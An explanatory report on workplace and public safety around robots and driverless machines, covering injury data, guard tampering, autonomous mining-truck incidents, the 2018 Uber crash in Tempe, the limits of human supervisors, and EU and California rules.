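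Lockout can take far longer than the job itself. Suppose a production line jams six times a shift, and each jam takes one minute to clear. If lockout and restarting add nine minutes each time, the line stops for an hour per shift instead of six minutes. Some faults are also hard to find with the power off, because a technician may need to watch a robot's arm move to see why it drops parts. She then needs other protection, such as running the robot very slowly and holding a switch that stops it when she lets go.

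A robot waiting for a signal can also look as if it is off. Layne describes a worker who was on top of a robot looking for tools when the moulding machine started its next cycle. Another worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed him. If the debris had stopped the forklift, clearing it may have allowed the forklift to restart.

### What the injury records miss

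Layne's 41 deaths are probably an undercount. US injury records had no separate code for robots, so he searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". The search would have missed a record that mentioned only a "manipulator". The share of deaths linked to maintenance rose from 42 percent in 1992–2004 to 73 percent in 2005–2017, but the later descriptions were more detailed, so maintenance may not have become more dangerous.

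Other counts differ. *Robot safety works both ways*, in Business Insurance, cites an earlier count of 61 deaths for 1992–2015 by researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), where Layne works. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015) reports 27 deaths between 1984 and 2013, based on incident reports from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. The totals depend on what counts as a robot and which incidents reach each agency.

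Deaths in Layne's study stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot may therefore have fallen, but worldwide installations are a poor measure of how many hours Americans spent near robots.

Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, 85 percent of which involved no more than seven days off work. About 58 percent of the injuries came from contact with objects or equipment, 21 percent from overexertion or awkward movement, and 11 percent from falls, slips and trips. The robot was in a cage in 150 claims and uncaged in 336, and the remaining records didn't give enough information to tell. These figures can't show how well cages work, because nobody counted how many robots had one.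 At least 202 claims involved a robot without power, and lockout can't prevent a strained back or a fall from a robot that is already off.

Claims fell by 51 percent over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues think better standards and technology may explain the fall, but their figures don't adjust for the number of robots or the hours people worked near them. Manufacturing claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. Service-sector claims rose from six to eight, which could be due to chance. The split between the sectors is also misleading, since 98 of the 158 service-sector claims came from temporary workers in manufacturing.

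*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015–2022, 23 of them involving mobile robots. The mobile robots mostly broke bones in people's legs and feet, while stationary robots mainly amputated fingers or fractured bones in the head and torso. A fence around a welding arm does not prevent the injuries caused by mobile robots. South Korea recorded 369 robot accidents that injured operators in 2009–2019, more than 95 percent of them in manufacturing, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*.

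### Guards that people defeat

A worker who skips lockout mainly endangers herself, but someone who disables a guard also endangers everyone who relies on it afterwards. For example, if a technician tapes a spare magnet over a gate switch, the robot keeps running while the gate is open, and a colleague may walk in expecting the robot to stop.

In the best-known survey on this, Germany's accident insurers estimated in 2006 that people had bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time. Common reasons were working faster and making setup or troubleshooting easier. The figure is a rough guide, since it is 20 years old and relies on questionnaires rather than inspections.

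Di Paco, Burattini and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI-Driven Safety Systems* that manufacturers mostly respond to tampering by putting warnings in the manual. The researchers are testing a prototype that uses cameras and radio tags to check the guards on a lathe with a robot beside it. If the lathe is running in automatic mode with its door open, the software reports tampering and can stop the machine. This could expose a magnet taped to the door's switch, because the cameras and tags don't depend on that switch.

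Di Paco and colleagues say that combining the two kinds of sensor reduces both missed tampering and false alarms. But a simple combination usually improves one at the expense of the other, as with two human reviewers. If either sensor can stop the machine, the system misses less tampering but gives more false alarms. Frequent false alarms would give workers a reason to bypass it too.

In a mine, the guard may be software that someone can switch off remotely. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes two driverless haul trucks that stopped after a trailer providing wireless coverage failed. Staff believed the trucks had lost their connection and sent two operators to recover them manually. According to WorkSafe WA, the trucks were still connected but had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and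 the control system was keeping a protective "bubble" around those vehicles.

Staff then deactivated the disconnected vehicles in the system. When they deactivated the last one, the bubble disappeared and the trucks resumed their previous task. Each truck sounded its horn twice and drove forward as the operators were about to board. One operator climbed into the cab and took control, while the other got out of the way.

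The operators in this account had misunderstood why the trucks had stopped; nobody was trying to save time by defeating a guard. The trucks were in "exception" mode, from which they could restart by themselves, rather than "suspended". Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators didn't look at them. WorkSafe WA also lists among the causes that staff could override critical safety functions, and notes that the trucks failed to detect a person about to board.

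### Failures at the boundary

People can also meet a driverless machine without defeating a guard when the boundary on the map doesn't match what they see on the ground. In WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a control room operator told a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection during a night shift. The intersection was in the control system but wasn't marked on the ground. A man driving a water cart towards the truck didn't know it would turn across the road. He tried to avoid it when he recognised its path, but the vehicles collided and he suffered minor injuries.

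The truck detected the water cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. At that speed, a truck that takes one second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second needs about 42 metres to stop, even if the other vehicle is stationary. The water cart had a screen for following the truck's path, but its driver wasn't fully aware of the planned turn. The screen served only as a warning, so it depended on someone noticing it.

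A boundary that depends on permission can fail when someone thinks it is safe to enter without it. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 214* (2015) describes supervisors who saw an empty haul truck leave a controlled single-lane area and assumed they could enter for a quick inspection. They didn't follow the entry procedure, which experienced people like them might be expected to enforce, and a loaded truck hit their vehicle on the way out. The report doesn't mention driverless trucks, but mines that use them rely on the same kind of procedure.

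Restoring a lost signal can be as dangerous as losing it. *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, describes a collision at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. After communications failed, an excavator operator lowered the bucket and left the cab. The connection returned while the operator was walking back, and a driverless truck waiting beside the excavator reversed into it. Nobody was hurt, and the regulator found no defect in the equipment. The truck appears to have worked as designed, but restoring the connection restarted it without anyone first checking that the area was clear.

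An automated container terminal could have the same problem when technicians enter a section that the control system has closed. If the system reopened the section after a fault while someone was still inside, cranes and driverless vehicles could start moving around them.

### Collisions in an empty zone

Driverless machines can still hit each other when people are kept out of the area. In March 2019, two of BHP's driverless trucks collided after heavy rain at its Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia, with nobody nearby. One was loaded and travelling at 27 km/h, and the other was empty and travelling at 14 km/h.

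The spacing between the trucks has to allow for road conditions. A truck at 27 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop if it slows by 2 metres per second every second. If a wet road halves that deceleration, the truck needs about 28 metres. A driver might feel the wheels slip and slow down, but a control room operator needs a report or an automatic measurement of the conditions. According to Fully Loaded, a transport magazine, the state regulator requires control room operators to be competent and make sound decisions, and considers it critical to verify local conditions. Mining Technology reports that the regulator's code of practice contained only a general statement about suspending work in bad weather.

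In 2026 a driverless truck fell down a drop at the Centinela mine in Chile after losing contact with its control system. Diario El Zonda's *Un camión sin conductor cayó en una mina de Antofagasta* reports that nobody was hurt and that investigators had not established whether the lost connection caused the fall. Diario Huarpe's *Camión autónomo cayó en una mina de Chile tras perder señal* explains that the trucks are supposed to brake and stay stopped when they lose the signal, but one on a slope or close to an edge may not have enough room to stop.

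A collision that damages only equipment can still put people at risk afterwards. Someone has to approach the wreck, which may be unstable, while other trucks are nearby.

### Does autonomous haulage reduce injuries?

Mining companies often present driverless trucks as a safety measure. After a haul truck collision, the mining safety magazine AMSJ reported that BMA, BHP's coal joint venture with Mitsubishi, saw a need to speed up automation. The company had already said that driverless trucks would improve safety and productivity. Rio Tinto and Fortescue made similar points to Australia's Mining Monthly. About 80 percent of Rio Tinto's haul trucks in the Pilbara were driverless, and Fortescue had more than 220 autonomous vehicles. Their statements described safety controls such as proximity detection and restricted access, but gave no injury rates. These companies also expect or gain productivity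 from automation, so they have another reason to promote it.

Accidents in "powered haulage", a category that includes trucks, loaders and locomotives, caused 13 of the 33 US mining deaths in 2025, according to KGUN 9's *U.S. Department of Labor reports fatality at Morenci mine*. Human drivers miss things that a driverless system might detect. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 240* (2016) describes a driver who did not see a large grader until after he had hit it, despite good conditions.

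Fewer injuries at a mine don't show that the trucks have become safer for the people still working there. Suppose a mine employs 400 truck drivers and 300 other people, and each group suffers one injury per 100 workers a year. If the mine automates its trucks and moves the drivers to safe jobs elsewhere, injuries fall from seven a year to three, although nothing has changed for the other 300 people. Even if their risk rose by a third, the mine would have only four injuries a year, and its owner could truthfully report a 43 percent fall.

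Removing 400 people from danger is still a real benefit, and probably the strongest argument for driverless haulage, but it doesn't mean that a driverless truck is less likely to hit someone. *REDECA*, a review of AI in workplace safety, reports that annual deaths on US farms fell from around 1,000 in the early 1990s to fewer than 600 in 2019, while the rate of fatal incidents stagnated. Deaths fell mainly because there were fewer workers.

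A haul truck may endanger people in other vehicles more than its own driver. In July 2026, a collision at Queensland's Peak Downs coal mine killed a passenger in a light vehicle and injured its driver, while the haul truck's driver was unhurt, according to RSHQ's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026), an early notice from the state's mining safety regulator. The passenger would still have been on the road if the truck had been driverless. To prevent a similar death, a driverless system would have to keep light vehicles away or stop the truck in time.

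The most useful comparison of manual and driverless trucks would measure injuries per hour among people who work near each kind, with similar roads, traffic and weather. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (2022) comes closer to this than company totals do, because it compares the two kinds at one Western Australian mine, using records of 998 safety incidents. Pascoe, in *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, also draws on the experiences of mineworkers who deal with the driverless system. But an incident may not injure anyone, and the records may not be equally complete, since a driver can leave a near miss unreported while a driverless truck may log every sudden stop.

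### Safer entry, layout and restarting

The easiest way to keep workers safe is to remove their reasons for entering the zone. If a sensor clogs every day, an engineer can move it to where a worker can clean it from outside the fence. Fixing the cause of jams, so that workers don't have to go in to clear them, does more than another reminder about lockout. For jobs that still require entry, switches and valves next to the gate make lockout quicker, and a separate low-speed mode gives technicians a safer way to watch the machine move.

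Workers who approach a stopped machine need to know whether it can restart. After the near miss with the two trucks, WorkSafe WA told mines to define the states in which a machine is safe to approach and make sure staff can recognise them in the field. It also told them to assess the risks before letting anyone override a safety control, and to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control. Remote control would have kept both operators away from the trucks.

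Layout matters inside the zone as well as at its edge. The 1984 operator might have survived if there had been enough space between the robot and the pole. Controls also have to be within safe reach. One of the Ohio claims came from a worker who reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand. In a mine, the map is part of the layout, so staff should mark a new road or intersection on the ground and tell the drivers who use the area before releasing it to the trucks.

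The Goonyella collision suggests that a truck that regains its connection should be able to report that it is ready, but should not move until someone has confirmed where everyone is. Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union goes further and argues that no vehicle should operate while a mineworker is on the ground in the area.

Such checks take a lot of time when a network fails often. If an outage stops 40 trucks and checking the area around each takes two minutes, one person needs 80 minutes to restart them all. Staff who do this several times a week will be tempted to assume the area is clear, and WorkSafe WA suspected that earlier communication problems had made the operators less alert to danger. A second wireless link may therefore prevent more injuries than a stricter restart procedure, because staff would have to follow the procedure less often.

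## Can a person watching the machine replace separation?

Nobody can fence off a public road or keep every walker out of an open field, and on some work sites staff have to work right next to the machine. In such places, companies often rely on a human on the loop, who watches the machine and stops it when something goes wrong. This person may sit in the vehicle, stand at the edge of the field or follow a video feed in a control room.

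A supervisor's reaction time adds to the machine's stopping distance. Suppose a driverless truck is travelling at 40 km/h and its supervisor takes three seconds to notice someone ahead, decide that the truck won't stop by itself and press the stop button. The truck covers about 33 metres before it starts to brake. If it then slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs another 31 metres, or 64 in total. With an automatic system that reacts in one second, it would stop in about 42 metres. To stop within 42 metres with the supervisor, the truck would have to travel at about 30 km/h.

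The three-second figure also applies only if she is looking at the right truck. If she watches six trucks and looks at each for five seconds in turn, a hazard could go unseen for 25 seconds, while the truck travels about 280 metres. A half-second delay in the video adds another 5 or 6 metres.

Supervision works much better at low speed. A field robot moving at 3 km/h covers only 2.5 metres in three seconds, so someone walking beside it has a reasonable chance of stopping it in time.

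### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is unusually detailed about the software and the person supervising it.

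The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. It was driving itself along a mapped route, with an operator in the driver's seat. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

| Time before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the centre console |
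| 5.6 seconds | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 seconds | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 seconds | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
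| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Disengages as the operator takes over | Steers left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system had detected the pedestrian early enough to stop. But Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record, it treated her as standing still or, after tracking her for a moment, as travelling along the next lane. It didn't predict that she would walk into the car's path.

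Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. At that moment, the car could already no longer avoid the crash within Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber also had not designed the car to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. If the car had braked at the limit from the start of the delay, and the brakes had responded instantly, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 18 mph.

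The operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the bottom of the console, where she had put the phone, for 34 percent of the time. She looked there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the driving system's tablet just beforehand, but its records show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

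She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times in all, so she had little reason to expect this trip to be different.

Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's path. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so they may overstate how well Volvo's system would have worked.

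Uber used to put two operators in each car but had removed the second, which left the remaining operator with more to do and nobody to notice that she was watching her phone. A camera in the car filmed her, but the company rarely checked such recordings.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

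According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and it needed about 29 metres to stop at Uber's braking limit. An operator who saw the pedestrian at that moment could have taken more than two seconds to react and still stopped in time. So the operator could have prevented this death, but Uber had no good reason to count on her doing so.

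After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars, monitored operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's safety systems available. It also changed its software to keep an object's tracking history and to brake as hard as its limit allowed even when that wouldn't prevent a crash. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

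### How long people take to regain control

The Tempe car also recorded a routine takeover about 19 minutes before the crash, when the operator took control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. In the crash, she began to steer about one second after she looked up and to brake at about 1.7 seconds. At around 40 mph, the car travels about 30 metres in 1.7 seconds.

Two takeovers by one person are too few to establish a typical time. In driving simulator experiments, people generally respond to an alarm within a few seconds, but the time varies widely between people and situations. Drivers who have been looking at a phone or another screen tend to take longer. A driver may touch the wheel before she understands the traffic around her, and her steering may be unsteady for some time afterwards.

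As with brakes, a supervisor's slowest responses matter more for safety than the average. Suppose a supervisor usually reacts in three seconds but takes eight seconds one time in 20. In those eight seconds, a truck at 40 km/h travels 89 metres before it starts to brake. A supervisor may also not react at all, especially since attention declines when people watch a system that rarely fails.

Most experiments also measure how long people take to respond after an alarm. In the Tempe crash, the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, so the operator had to notice the danger herself. A system can't warn anyone about a hazard it hasn't recognised, which was also the problem in the 2016 Tesla crash.

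### Answering a stopped car's questions

Driverless taxi companies such as Waymo also employ people to help cars remotely, but these people don't have to brake in time to save someone. If roadworks block a street, the car can stop and prompt a *remote assistant* to check the camera images and decide whether it may use the lane on the other side of the cones. The car then does the driving, and the passengers wait if she takes 20 seconds to answer. A *remote driver*, by contrast, steers or brakes the vehicle herself, so her reaction time and any video delay affect how soon it responds.

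Remote assistants can still make dangerous mistakes, such as telling a car that a lane is clear when a worker is kneeling behind a barrier. The car therefore has to keep checking for people after the assistant answers, and stop if it detects anyone.

Stopping can also be dangerous if the car is blocking a fire engine. California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for such cases after complaints that driverless vehicles had blocked emergency responders or driven into crime scenes. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that companies must give emergency crews a communication link and answer them within 30 seconds. If officials order driverless vehicles out of an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. The rules also set licensing, permit and training standards for remote drivers and assistants.

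A thirty-second wait may be acceptable when a firefighter needs someone to move a parked car, but a car moving at 40 km/h travels more than 330 metres in that time.

One assistant can serve many cars as long as they don't all need help at once. Suppose a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights and 200 taxis need help at the same time. Ten assistants who each spend 30 seconds per taxi would need ten minutes to help them all. The taxis would need a safe place to wait, because a queue at a junction could block the crews dealing with the power cut.

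California also requires companies to test with a safety driver before they test without one, and to do both before they apply to offer a commercial service. The software is least reliable during the first stage, when the safety driver has to prevent collisions, as the operator in Tempe had to.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers autonomous mobile machines such as warehouse vehicles and many field robots. The manufacturer must use one or both of two protections, depending on the risk assessment:

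- The machine works in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around its edge.
- The machine has devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby if these could create a risk.

A manufacturer can't choose a human supervisor as a third option. The machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving it orders. This is the main difference from Uber's test car, which relied on its operator for emergency braking.

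The regulation provides for a supervisor, who oversees the machine remotely but doesn't have to watch it constantly. Where a *supervisory function* is relevant, it must give her a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and alert her to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need her intervention. She may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

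The function must allow the supervisor to give these orders only when she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. This condition makes sense for a restart. At the Goonyella mine, where a truck backed into an excavator after its connection returned, it might have forced someone to look before the truck moved. But read literally, the condition also applies to stopping, so a supervisor whose camera had failed could not send a remote stop order. A manufacturer could reduce this danger by making the machine stop automatically when the video fails.

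The choice between a human-free zone and detecting people leaves difficult questions to the risk assessment. In an open field, where a fence may be impractical, a manufacturer might rely on detection alone. The regulation's text on this choice sets no minimum detection rate. Tall crops or dust can hide a person from the sensors, and a supervisor with the same camera view might not see the person either.

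The regulation also excludes road vehicles covered by the EU's separate vehicle rules and farm tractors covered by the EU's tractor regulation, though not the machinery mounted on them. Two machines doing similar farm work could therefore fall under different laws if only one of them legally counts as a tractor.

### California's rule on driverless tractors

Section 3441(b) of California's workplace safety code requires a person on board self-propelled farm equipment that is moving under its own power. The equipment must have "an operator stationed at the vehicular controls", as Precision Farming Dealer quotes the rule. The rule dates from the 1970s and, according to the farm news service Agri-Pulse, was a response to rollovers and to deaths and injuries among workers who jumped off moving machines.

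The state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board has twice refused to change it. In 2019 it turned down a request from equipment manufacturers. In June 2022 it voted four to three to reject one from Monarch Tractor, which makes a tractor that can drive itself. According to a staff evaluation by the California Department of Industrial Relations, two employers in northern California had been allowed to use Monarch's tractor since August 2021 under an experimental exemption valid for up to five years.

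Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, did not have enough evidence from that trial to conclude that an autonomous tractor was as safe as one with a human operator, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Proposed Petition Decision*. Monarch said its tractors had run for more than 1,300 hours without an accident, injury or close call, Agri-Pulse reported. Even if that record was complete, the true rate could be as high as about one such event every 430 hours, the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval. One board member thought workers at the two farms would be afraid to speak up, so close calls may have gone unreported.

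Cal/OSHA later issued a memo that allows driverless tractors if no workers are in the danger zone. In practice, a California farmer can put an operator on the tractor or keep workers out of the field. The tractor can't operate near people without an operator aboard, however good its sensors are.

In November 2024 the board ordered a study of possible reforms, according to Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees*. An advisory committee of growers, manufacturers, unions and researchers found almost no data on injuries involving autonomous tractors, in California or abroad, because accident records generally don't separate them from ordinary ones. Agency staff then gave the board four options:

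- allow only light, slow, low-powered autonomous machines in fields with people
- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing
- have Cal/OSHA approve autonomous machines before companies sell or use them commercially, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses
- make no new rules for now

The first option has the clearest basis in physics, because a slow machine stops sooner and a light one does less damage. But it wouldn't help a grower who wants a full-sized tractor to work near people. The second could repeat Uber's mistake if the observer were the only protection. Under the third, the agency could look at each machine's sensors and brakes, but Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers warned that hundreds of applications would overwhelm the agency.

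Farm groups also argue that the current rule harms the people it is supposed to protect. A driver can die when a tractor rolls over or breathe in pesticide while spraying, and a driverless tractor avoids both risks. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau called the situation "absurd", because similar machines already work without a rider in parks and along roadsides. The safety argument is strong for empty fields, where the memo already allows driverless machines. When other workers are nearby, the benefit to the driver has to outweigh any added risk to those workers, and nobody has the injury data to compare the two.

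Rob Carrion, a union representative on the committee, wanted more information on accidents and near misses. John Shutske, an engineering professor who advised it, was among the experts who called for several layers of protection: design standards, map boundaries, warnings to workers, recorders that log near misses, and a performance test for models that will work near people. This is closer to the EU's approach than to California's current rule, because most of those protections don't depend on someone watching the tractor.

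The board's chair said the board would not decide soon. At the end of August, Coryell (2026) reported in *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County’s vineyards?* that state code still required human direction. The requirement affects organic vineyards that could use autonomous machines to fight plant disease with ultraviolet lamps instead of spray.

### What a supervisor can add

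The best argument for supervision is that designers can't anticipate everything. A person can recognise that a police officer is waving cars away from a crime scene even if the software has no rule for it. Before the Tempe crash, another Uber operator took control when an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane. The operator steered away and hit a parked car, which was probably better than a head-on collision.

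People are also useful for checking the area before a stopped machine restarts. A supervisor then has minutes rather than seconds to decide, so she can phone the site, ask a colleague to look behind the machine, or wait.

Accountability is a weaker argument, because a supervisor can become a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame for her employer. The Tempe operator chose to watch a television show, but it was Uber's decision to rely on her alone. The law can also hold a company responsible without requiring a supervisor in the vehicle. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless car for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a citation because there was no driver. Under the state's new rules, police can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance for a moving violation.

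Using a supervisor as the last barrier can also lead companies to leave out better ones. Suppose a vehicle's main system misses a person once in 1,000 encounters, and a supervisor stops the vehicle in time in half of those cases. The vehicle will then fail to stop once in 2,000 encounters. If the supervisor were replaced by a separate automatic brake that fails one time in 100, for reasons unrelated to the main system's misses, the vehicle would fail to stop once in 100,000 encounters. A company that disabled the brake and relied on the supervisor would make a failure to stop 50 times as likely.

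The supervisor could still halve the failures that remain with the brake in place, if she did as well in those cases. But she may be more useful for decisions she can make in advance. If she hears that a school group will cross the site at noon, she can stop the machines at five to twelve.
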